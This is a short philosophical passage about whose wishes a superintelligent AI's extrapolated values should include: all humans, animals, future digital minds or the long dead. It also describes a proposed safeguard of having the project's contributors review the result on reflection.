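They would also have to decide whose wishes to include. Some people's wishes might become horrifying when extrapolated. One proposed safeguard is to extrapolate everyone's wishes, check whether the project's contributors would accept the result on reflection, and fall back on a simpler version if they would not. With that safeguard, the AI could include animals' wishes too. One objection is that animals do not fund the project, cannot obstruct it and will not be angry at being left out, so including all humans and nobody else is the more natural point of agreement.

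Digital minds that do not yet exist are in the same position as the animals. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* includes among its open questions how to guide a superintelligence without starting only from human interests. If the AI counted only the wishes of people alive when it was switched on, the soldiers at Cannae would have no vote. They would depend on those people caring about them after long reflection. That may be more likely than finding a party willing to give up galaxies for them today.
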